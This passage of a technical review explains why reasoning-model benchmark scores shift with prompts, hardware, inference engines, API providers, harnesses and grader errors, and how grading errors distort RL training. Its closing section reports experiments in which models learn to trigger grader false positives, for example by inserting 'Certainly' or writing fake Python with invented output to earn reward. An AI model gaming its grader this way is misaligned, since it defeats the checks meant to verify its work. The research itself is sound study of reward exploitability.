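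Prompts also affect scores. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, and developers train each instruction-following model with a particular one. These models did best when the harness used their own template with a mathematics-specific instruction, and they lost accuracy when it used no template. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one, so giving every model the same format can favor some models over others.

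Sun and colleagues measured smaller effects more precisely by averaging 64 runs for each setting. Rerunning an identical set-up changed scores by at most 1.4 points. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed scores by less than 2 points. Switching between published versions of the AIME problems, which differ in whether they include code describing the figures, changed scores by up to 3.9 points.

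The order of the options in GPQA-Diamond had a larger effect, mostly above 5 points. Models generally did best when the correct answer was always option A, which is the default in some open evaluation frameworks. Sun and colleagues used that order as their baseline, which may explain much of why their scores for four R1-Distill models were 2.2 to 6.5 points higher than DeepSeek's published ones.

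### Hardware and inference software

A model often gives different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable token. This happens because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The number and type of GPUs and the batch size (how many prompts the system processes together) all affect that order.

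When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run put "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, while another run put "know" ahead. Everything the model wrote after that token could then differ. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because their responses are long and their top two tokens often have similar probabilities.

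Yuan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-7B at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its AIME24 scores was 9.15 points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. On MATH-500, its responses differed across the combinations for more than 90% of the problems in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32.

These rounding effects seem to behave like a change of seed. Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and averaged 16 runs, and R1-Distill-7B's AIME24 score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six BF16 configurations. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of this model, which implies that changing the seeds alone would give about 1.6 points for averages of 16 runs. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 runs, their figure fell to 0.4 points. Averaging many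 sampled runs therefore removes most of the variation, which a single run at temperature 0 would only hide.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found larger hardware effects. Across five computing clusters, the AIME24 score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model varied by up to 8 points, and R1-Distill-7B's varied by up to 6. If each score averaged ten runs, their usual number for AIME24, the best and worst of five clusters would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone. The 6-point spread is therefore unremarkable, while the 8-point spread is harder to attribute to chance, though it is also the largest they report.

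FP32 reduces the variation at temperature 0 but doubles memory use and running time. LayerCast, a compromise by Yuan and colleagues, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) repeat only the last step of the calculation in FP32, and only when the leading tokens are close. This added at most 4% to the running time and made more outputs identical across two 16-bit formats, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

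The inference engine, the software that runs the model, can cause much larger errors than rounding does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five open models on six engines, with the same prompts and hardware and a temperature of 0. R1-Distill-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K with Hugging Face's transformers library and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

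Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain most of that 16.6-point gap. One was a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. Removing it raised the score by 11.7 points. The other was an extra start-of-text token, which Ollama inserted even when set to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing that raised the score by 7.4 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap. The score of Qwen3-4B, whose template has no such token, varied by only 0.4 points across the engines on this benchmark.

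After correcting such defaults, Pape and colleagues still found differences of up to several points, but no numerical optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores. Many of these differences are probably the variation that Yuan and colleagues measured, which resembles the effect of changing the random seed. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, one caching feature changed R1-Distill-7B's score by 3.5 points, or only seven questions.

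Readers often can't tell which engine produced a score. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open models locally without releasing code, and only 36% of them named the engine. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues tested three small non-reasoning models and attributed about 39% of the variability under default settings to the engine. The rest came from random sampling and from differences between the engines' default settings, which evaluators can control.

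### API providers

Many evaluators send prompts to a company that hosts the model, so they don't control the engine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, calls these providers the biggest source of evaluation errors. It ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, with four runs for each combination of model and provider.

Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or truncated responses. Several applied a lower token limit than they advertised. One ignored the reasoning-effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high effort. These problems affected newer models more, which is awkward because evaluators want to test them as soon as they come out.

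In this test, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers. That policy suits a comparison of providers, but in a comparison of models it would lower a model's score because of its provider's errors. For its published scores, Epoch AI normally reruns the test until no failed requests remain.

The prompt and temperature mattered less. Epoch AI found that four widely used evaluation libraries each had a different GPQA-Diamond prompt, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. Across different prompts and temperatures, gpt-oss had average scores from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. This result applies to a recent reasoning model on a simple multiple-choice test, and smaller or older models may be more sensitive.

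### Which training gains survived a rerun

Hochlehnert and colleagues used their findings to re-evaluate published models under controlled conditions. They ran every model in lighteval on the same type of rented machine. They tuned the sampling settings for each model, used its appropriate chat template and ran AIME with ten seeds. Ten of the models were R1-Distill models trained further with reinforcement learning.

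The table shows six of these ten. All six started from R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7% on AIME24 and 22.3% on AIME25. The gains, in percentage points, and their standard errors are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Model | AIME24 score | Gain on AIME24 (standard error) | Gain on AIME25 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 (2.6) | 8.0 (2.1) |
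| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 7.6 (2.0) | 4.7 (2.0) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 6.0 (2.3) | 1.7 (2.6) |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 3.3 (2.4) | 1.7 (2.1) |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 2.6 (2.9) | 0.4 (2.4) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. They found modest gains for FastCuRL and II-Thought, and no significant gain for STILL-3 or the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points.

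Their argument is too strict in one respect. They point out that the new models' average scores fall within the range of R1-Distill-1.5B's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. FastCuRL's gain on AIME24 is as convincing as DeepScaleR's when measured against the standard errors, and STILL-3's is also more than two standard errors. The broader conclusion still holds, because the other seven models show no such gain on AIME24.

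Hochlehnert and colleagues also interpret FastCuRL's smaller gain on AIME25 as overfitting, meaning the model improved more on familiar problems than on new ones. The drop from 7.6 to 4.7 points is only about one standard error, so chance could explain it. The standard errors also cover only random variation on two fixed sets of 30 problems, so they don't show how large the gains would be on other problems.

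The result applies only to models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning on base models produced gains far too large for noise to explain. For example, Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 51.7% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning also gave large, consistent improvements.

### Agent harnesses

An agent harness lets a model use tools, such as a command line, over many steps, so it affects how the model works on a problem as well as how the answer is graded. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. More tools don't always help. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three open agent harnesses with direct answering.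 On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3.5-27B solved 8 to 13 questions in each harness that it had missed when answering directly, but missed 18 to 36 that it had solved. The four set-ups together solved 175 of the 198 questions, compared with 159 for direct answering alone. Four direct attempts would probably also have solved more questions than one attempt, so the harnesses may account for only part of that gain. Removing the tool descriptions from one harness raised Kimi-K2.6's correct attempts on AIME 2026 from 104 to 116 out of 120.

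### What system cards disclose

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends that evaluation reports disclose the harness, tools, reasoning setting and budget, including tokens and retries. It also recommends choosing the harness according to the purpose of the test. A test of the most a model can do should use the strongest credible harness for that model. A comparison between models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same harness or set of harnesses. A test of a model's safeguards should use a set-up that draws out the strongest credible attack.

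The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 gives some of this information. According to Digital Applied (2026), its coding scores are averages of five trials at maximum reasoning effort with default sampling, unless the card notes otherwise. The competitors' figures come from their own developers' cards, so the comparison between companies mixes harnesses. Effort has a large effect on scores. On the hardest part of the coding benchmark FrontierCode, the model family's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum. Two days after publication, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) corrected the model's best effort level on another benchmark from maximum to high.

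Outside evaluators can match only some of these settings. The model's API doesn't accept temperature, top-p or top-k (another limit on which tokens the model can choose), as 3h4x (2026) points out in *Claude Fable 5*. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the provider, a temperature of 1 (presumably the default), a limit of 128,000 output tokens and maximum effort alongside its scores.

Sometimes a model other than the one being tested writes the answer. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in an index run by Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers, so its score reflects both models. Vals AI published two sets of scores, only one of which includes those answers.

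## Grading errors that look like differences between models

Models write their answers in different ways, and training can change how a model writes. A grader may therefore reject many of one model's correct answers and few of another's.

### How error rates distort a score

Let a be the share of a model's responses that are correct, α the grader's false-negative rate (one minus its recall) and β its false-positive rate. The grader accepts a share 1 − α of the correct answers and a share β of the wrong ones, so the measured score is

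$$s = a(1-\alpha) + (1-a)\beta$$

If two models have the same α and β, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β. As long as α + β is below 1, the measured gap is too small but the models stay in the correct order. If the error rates differ between models, the order can change.

Suppose model X solves 440 of 500 problems (88%) and model Y solves 400 (80%). The grader accepts no wrong answers, but X often uses an unusual notation, so the grader rejects 15% of X's correct answers (66) and 4% of Y's (16). X then scores 74.8% and Y scores 76.8%, so Y appears to lead by two points even though X's true accuracy is eight points higher.

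Sang and colleagues found a real case when they ran four Qwen3 models with thinking mode off on MATH-500 and two years of AIME. The prompt asked for an "Answer:" line, and the grader rejected correct answers that the models put in a box instead. The last column shows these rejected answers as a share of all correct answers.

| Model | Score as graded | Correct but rejected | Score with those restored | False-negative rate |
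|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 18.1% | 53.7% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 9.5% | 64.8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.5% | 3.9% | 52.4% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.4% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 5% |

The smallest model moves from last place to second, ahead of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These scores still come from one awkward prompt, which seems to have harmed the models' reasoning as well. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, all four models scored between 80% and 84% on MATH-500.

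For very strong models, grading errors can make up most of the recorded failures. Suppose a model answers 500 problems ten times each and gets 4,950 of the 5,000 responses right. A grader that rejects 2% of correct answers and all wrong ones records 149 failures, and 99 of them are its own mistakes. The score is 97% instead of 99%, and anyone who reads the failures to learn what the model can't do will mostly find correct answers. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the same grader would record 2,060 failures, only 60 of them mistaken. In general, the grader's share of the recorded failures is

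$$\frac{a\alpha}{a\alpha + (1-a)(1-\beta)}$$

### Correcting a score

Solving the first formula for a gives the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{s-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

In the earlier hypothetical MATH-500 run, correcting the measured score of 72.4% with an α of 10% and a β of 2% recovers the true accuracy of 80%. The correction requires α + β to be below 1 and both error rates to have been measured on this model's responses to this benchmark, under the same prompt.

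Those measurements also have errors. If people check 200 correct answers and find that the grader rejected 20, the estimate of α is 10% with a standard error of 2.1 points. That alone gives the corrected score of 80% a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is too large to distinguish two models whose scores differ by two points.

Correcting every model's score with the same error rate can make a comparison worse. If Sang and colleagues had measured the rate on Qwen3-8B and applied it to the others, the corrected scores would have been 41.7% for Qwen3-4B and 56.7% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's apparent lead would have grown from 12.8 points to 15. Restoring the rejected answers instead puts Qwen3-32B 2.6 points behind.

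### One training run under four graders

Sang and colleagues also developed CRISP, a method for shortening a model's reasoning. They instruct Qwen3 to be concise, then train a copy, which doesn't see the instruction, to match the instructed model's token probabilities. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-8B's typical MATH-500 response shrank from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The training objective doesn't reward correct answers, so a large gain in mathematical ability would be surprising.

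*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* applies the three graders described earlier to MATH-500 responses from before and after this training. Grader A reads only "Answer:" lines, B also reads boxed answers, and C is Math-Verify.

| Grader | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Change | Change for Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.4 | +49.1 |
| B | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.6 | +12.8 |
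| C | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.4 | −3.5 |

The post recommends applying one grader to both versions of a model. This is necessary but not sufficient, because every row of this table already does it, yet some rows show an improvement and others don't.

Most of grader A's jump must come from the trained model's use of the "Answer:" line that the prompt requested. A and B compare strings in the same way and differ only in whether they read the box, yet B shows a gain of just 7.6 points, so the "Answer:" line accounts for the other 58.9. The post attributes the jump to simpler notation, since the trained model tends to write 1/2 where the original wrote `\dfrac{1}{2}`, but that can't be the main cause because it would affect both graders.

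Grader C shows a loss because some of the trained model's responses contain an "Answer:" line but no box. Math-Verify's default extraction reads plain text only when it is a number or an arithmetic expression that starts with a digit. It misses names such as "Evelyn", option letters, and fractions or sets without LaTeX delimiters.

Grader D, the fourth, accepts answers in either format. It runs Math-Verify as usual, then boxes whatever follows "Answer:" and runs Math-Verify again. It accepts the response if either run does, so it may credit a few responses that give two conflicting answers.

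Grader D marks another 129 of the trained Qwen3-8B's 4,000 responses correct, which raises its score to 96.2%. It adds at most 0.7 points to the untrained models' scores. The loss therefore shrinks from 3.4 points to between 0.1 and 0.9, and with a standard error of about 0.4 points it could be zero. For Qwen3-14B, grader D turns the loss of 3.5 points into a gain of 1.2 to 1.9.

On harder problems, CRISP may cause a real loss of accuracy. A later model card, FriendliAI's *CRISP Qwen3 8B v2*, lists 95.7% on MATH-500 for both the original model and the first version of CRISP, but on AIME25 the score falls from 70.4% to 58.8%. A change of format is unlikely to explain the drop, because Math-Verify can read AIME's whole-number answers from an "Answer:" line. The drop equals three or four problems out of 30, and part of it may be due to chance.

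### Seven papers and their baselines

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a May 2025 essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, compared the untrained models' scores in seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers with the developers' official figures or with the standardised re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained model, and in several cases even the trained model scored below the official or re-evaluated figure for the untrained one.

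*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), is one of the seven. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including a random one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), is another. The table compares both papers' MATH-500 results with the higher baselines from Hochlehnert and colleagues. The first two rows use the gains that the essay quotes.

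| Training | Reported baseline | Higher baseline | Score after training | Reported gain | Gain over higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward, 7B model | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Correct-answer reward, 7B model | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.2% | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| One training example, 1.5B model | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| One training example, 7B model | 51.0% | 64.3% | 79.2% | 28.2 | 14.9 |

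Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the first paper, makes the same adjustment and finds that the gain from rewarding any response that contains a box almost disappears.

The answer format is the suspected fault in a third paper, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. The untrained model often failed to follow the format that the GSM8K test required. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, the untrained model scores higher than the trained one when the prompt asks for the answer in `\boxed{}`.

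The higher baseline for the 7B model is credible because two other reinforcement-learning papers, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report 64.8% and 63.6% for it. But the last column of the table compares scores from different harnesses, and a harness that raises the untrained model's score by 15 points might raise the trained model's too. The essay shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not how large the real gains are. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish model weights and individual responses so that others can find out.

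### What the criticised researchers found

In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Wang and colleagues examine how much of the gain comes from format by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward for any answer the grader could parse, right or wrong. This raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 65.0%, so they now describe their 73.6% score as an improvement of 8.6 points beyond format correction.

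That might mean the untrained model had been solving the problems but writing the answers in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues tested this by having QwQ-32B judge whether each response contained the correct answer, boxed or not.

| | Before training | After 60 steps | After 1,860 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a box | 59.6% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Score from the rule-based grader | 36.0% | 69.8% | 74.0% |
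| Score from the judge | 35.8% | 70.6% | 74.6% |

The judge and the rules give almost the same scores throughout, so answer extraction explains very little of the gain. Many of the untrained model's responses didn't contain the correct answer, probably because of repetition. About 40% of the 1.5B model's responses and 20% of the 7B model's ended in repeated text, compared with about 2% for a Llama model, and training taught the two models to finish their responses.

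A better prompt can achieve much of this gain without training. When Wang and colleagues put their single training problem in the prompt with a solution the model had written, the 7B model scored 75.4%, 3.8 points below its trained score. The 1.5B model rose to 59.0%, 13.8 points below its trained score. The choice of example matters, since four examples supplied by Qwen's developers took the 7B model only to 59.2%.

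Shao and colleagues responded with more evidence that the baseline depends on the prompt. Their *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained 7B model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. They say their training results hold across several prompts. Still, if filler text can add nearly as much as random rewards did (21.4 points), a gain over the default prompt is weak evidence of better reasoning.

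### Why random rewards might help

Random rewards still seem to produce a gain of about six points over the higher baseline. The size is uncertain because *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an early account on Interconnects by one of the researchers, put the original gain at 15.8 points instead of 21.4. Any consistent gain is surprising, because if a coin flip decides each reward, good and bad responses are equally likely to earn it and the updates should cancel out on average.

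Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far training can move a token's probability from its old value. With a limit of 20%, training stops raising a token that started at 5% once it passes 6%. A token that started at 90% would have a ceiling of 108%, so the limit never stops it from rising. Clipping therefore blocks more increases for rare tokens than for common ones, and random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models often write out a program and predict its output without running it. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses that do this from 65% to over 90%. Llama3 and OLMo2 models, which have different habits, often gained nothing.

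However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping took effect in at most 0.2% of cases when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on random rewards, which is too rare to provide a useful signal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that Shao and colleagues' appendix includes occasional successful runs without clipping.

Contamination is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that Qwen2.5's original training data included MATH-500 problems and solutions, so random updates help it retrieve memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi cite strong evidence that the data included them. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark of new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

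The random-reward gains also largely disappeared on AIME25, a contest held after the model's release. Contamination could explain this, but AIME25 is also much harder than MATH-500, and that difference could explain it equally well. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that many such surprising results appear only when a model can already solve many of the test problems within several attempts. Llama gained from uninformative rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle even though it almost never writes code, so the habit of writing code can't explain every case.

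The training set-up also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained with random rewards on mathematics prompts. When the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues stress that the result also depends on the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

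Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The evidence against clipping as the main cause looks strong, but MATH-500 can't separate memorisation from ability in a model that is good at mathematics and familiar with the problems. A better test would use new problems that the untrained model solves about as often as those in MATH-500.

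### When learning a format is a real improvement

Whether a format gain counts as progress depends on what the score is for. If a program must read the model's answer from an "Answer:" line, the CRISP model is far more useful than the original, and grader A measures that correctly. The prompt asked for that line, so the original model also failed to follow an instruction. But most readers take a MATH-500 score as a measure of mathematical ability, so the 66-point gain is misleading to them.

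The case for counting a gain as real is stronger when the model has learned to finish its responses. A response that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit is useless to any reader, so the gain in Wang and colleagues' experiment is real even though much of it doesn't come from better mathematics. A developer would still want to know that one example in the prompt can provide most of the gain for the 7B model.

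The case for a real improvement is weakest when a model already stated its answer clearly in words and then learned to put it in a box without being asked to. A person comparing its responses from before and after the change would see no improvement.

*The Emperor's New Reasoning* (2025) studies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, and attributes most of the gains to format alignment.

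### Re-scoring both models' responses

Researchers can measure the effect of the grader without repeating any training. They store the responses of the untrained and trained models, then score both sets with the original grader and with a second one that accepts a clearly stated answer in any format. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, calls the part of the gain that disappears under the second grader the format gain:

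$$D = (s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{base}}) - (s'_{\text{trained}} - s'_{\text{base}})$$

Here s is the original grader's score and s′ is the second grader's. If the second grader were perfect and the original accepted no wrong answers, D would equal the drop in the share of responses that the original grader wrongly rejects. A model can therefore gain D points by putting more of its correct answers in a box, without solving more problems.

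Lyu applied this to models that other researchers had trained with mathematics rewards, testing them on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models showed clear gains. The average gain was 22.5 points with the original graders, which were copied from public code, but 4.0 points when Lyu's extractor scored the same responses, so the format gain was 82% of the total. Among responses with a readable answer, 26.6% of those from the untrained models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models.

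Lyu included only comparisons with a clear reported gain, which favours cases where the original grader inflated the gain. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers the figure to 75%. Using language models instead of Lyu's extractor to read a sample of the responses gives a figure of 77% for the format gain.

The 82% doesn't apply to the gains published by the models' developers. Lyu wrote the prompts and used some graders on benchmarks where the graders' developers had not used them. Format gain made up only 56% of the gain measured with the Qwen2.5-Math grader, which can also find option letters in ordinary text. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, the share was 2.1%, with a confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before that training, the model already used the box when the prompt asked for it.

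A second grader can also be wrong. On 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points under two graders that read only the box, but 9.8 under Lyu's extractor. The gain was 1.0 under the Qwen2.5-Math grader, because it detected answers from the untrained model that Lyu's extractor had missed. Under a grader that searched for an "Answer:" line, the score fell by 1.8 points. When graders disagree this much, people should read a sample of the disputed responses from both models, without knowing which model wrote them.

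Lyu also recommends reporting how often the original grader finds any answer in the untrained model's responses, which researchers can check before training. If the rate is low, they should find out whether the model is using another format or failing to answer. Re-scoring can recover answers in another format. If the model repeats itself or stops early, researchers need to rerun it with a better prompt or a higher token limit and compare the trained model with that stronger baseline.

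## What grading errors do when the grader is the training reward

GRPO compares each reward with the average of its group, so one grading error changes the advantage of every response to a problem. Suppose four of eight responses are correct. With perfect grading, the correct responses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If the grader rejects one correct response, that response gets −0.77, the same as the wrong ones, and the other three correct responses get +1.29. If the grader accepts one wrong response, that response gets +0.77, the same as the correct ones, and the other three wrong responses get −1.29.

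A single error like this hardly matters in a run with many thousands of verdicts. The damage from many errors depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the grader's false-negative rate α and false-positive rate β stay the same however the responses are written. The average reward is then 1 − α for a correct response and β for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward s from both, which leaves the gap between them unchanged:

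$$(1-\alpha-s)-(\beta-s)=1-\alpha-\beta=J$$

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate. The same factor appeared earlier in the measured gap between two models.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is therefore

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\qquad s=a(1-\alpha)+(1-a)\beta$$

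where a is the model's true chance of solving the problem. For example, take a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and a grader that accepts 30% of wrong responses but rejects no correct ones. J is 0.7, s is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the gap is 0.7/0.483, or 1.45. A perfect grader would give 1/0.3, or 3.33. The signal has lost more than half its strength, although J is still 0.7.

| Grader | J | Gap if the model solves 10% | Gap if it solves 50% | Gap if it solves 90% |
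|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Rejects 30% of correct responses | 0.7 | 2.74 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Accepts 30% of wrong responses | 0.7 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 2.74 |

By this calculation, random false positives do more harm on problems the model rarely solves, and random false negatives do more harm on problems it usually solves.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this gap and use it to predict how accuracy changes during training. It rises towards 100% when J is positive, drifts when J is 0, and falls when J is negative. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming problems with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. Gupta and Joshi report three of the final scores, which were 20.8% with clean rewards and, at J = 0.3, 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false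 positives. This difference fits the table for a model that fails most problems.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Their equations suggest a longer delay near the end of training. With no false negatives, the remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of the number of steps, so cutting it by a factor of 100 takes about 10 times as many steps. With any random false negatives, the same cut takes about 100 times as many. Training runs have a fixed budget, so slower learning usually means a lower final score.

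Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level. J alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome of training, even when the errors are random. Random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores in the experiments described in the previous section, even though their J is 0.

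If developers know both error rates, they can correct rewards as they correct scores. The adjusted reward (r − β)/J averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. This adjustment has no effect if it is made before GRPO normalizes rewards within the group, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it, so the correction must come afterwards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that the correction is exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and approximate for GRPO itself. When the error rates are the same for every problem, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by the same number, much like raising the learning rate.

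### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same whatever the model writes. Most of the errors described in earlier sections break this assumption. If the reference answer is 1/2, a string grader that rejects 0.5 always rejects it and always accepts 1/2, so the model can change the grader's error rate by changing how it writes the answer.

Suppose the grader accepts a share s<sub>k</sub> of one kind of response. The average advantage of that kind is

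$$\frac{s_k-s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

This formula doesn't include correctness, so training makes a kind of response more common if the grader accepts it more often than average. For example, 1% of a model's responses might be of a kind that is always wrong but always accepted, while the grader is perfect on the rest, half of which are correct. The false positive rate would be only 2% and J would be 0.98, which suggests almost undisturbed learning. But the faulty kind would get an average advantage of +0.99, the same as a correct response.

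Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors in a task where they could compute every correct verdict. The model had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers and put the result in a box. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect grader and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new problems, with four responses to each. They then tested each model on 500 further problems. The table gives the share of responses that were truly correct.

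| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects any response with a certain LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
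| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random grading errors delay learning but lead to similar final performance. This understates the effect on OLMo3-7B, which finished 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of its correct responses. Longer training might have closed the gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

Systematic false positives had a different effect. With the 10% tolerance, the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly every response in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

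The two trigger words led to different results because the model learned a style of response along with the word. Responses that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly sound arithmetic. With "python" as the trigger, the model wrote what looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Training rewarded this more than working out the answer, and accuracy collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues predict which triggers are harmful using a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect grader. The conditional advantage is positive if these responses are correct more often than others. They trained OLMo3-7B with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

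| Trigger phrase | Share of responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage. The rarer one had no lasting effect because the model learned to solve the problems without it, while the more common one led the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering. A phrase that is correlated with good answers tends to cause a plateau even if it is rare, because it becomes more common as the model improves.

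Training with a grader that has a lower error rate can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers by accepting only those on one side of the correct value. The grader initially made fewer errors, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The tolerances in the main experiment, 10% and 100%, are far looser than those of ordinary mathematics graders. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller model that already followed instructions, collapsed at every tolerance tested except 0.01%, where it plateaued. The chained grader in Xin's audit also uses 0.01%. That tolerance is risky in this task because the answers have many digits. A grader using it would accept 1,044 when the correct answer is 1,043.9201.

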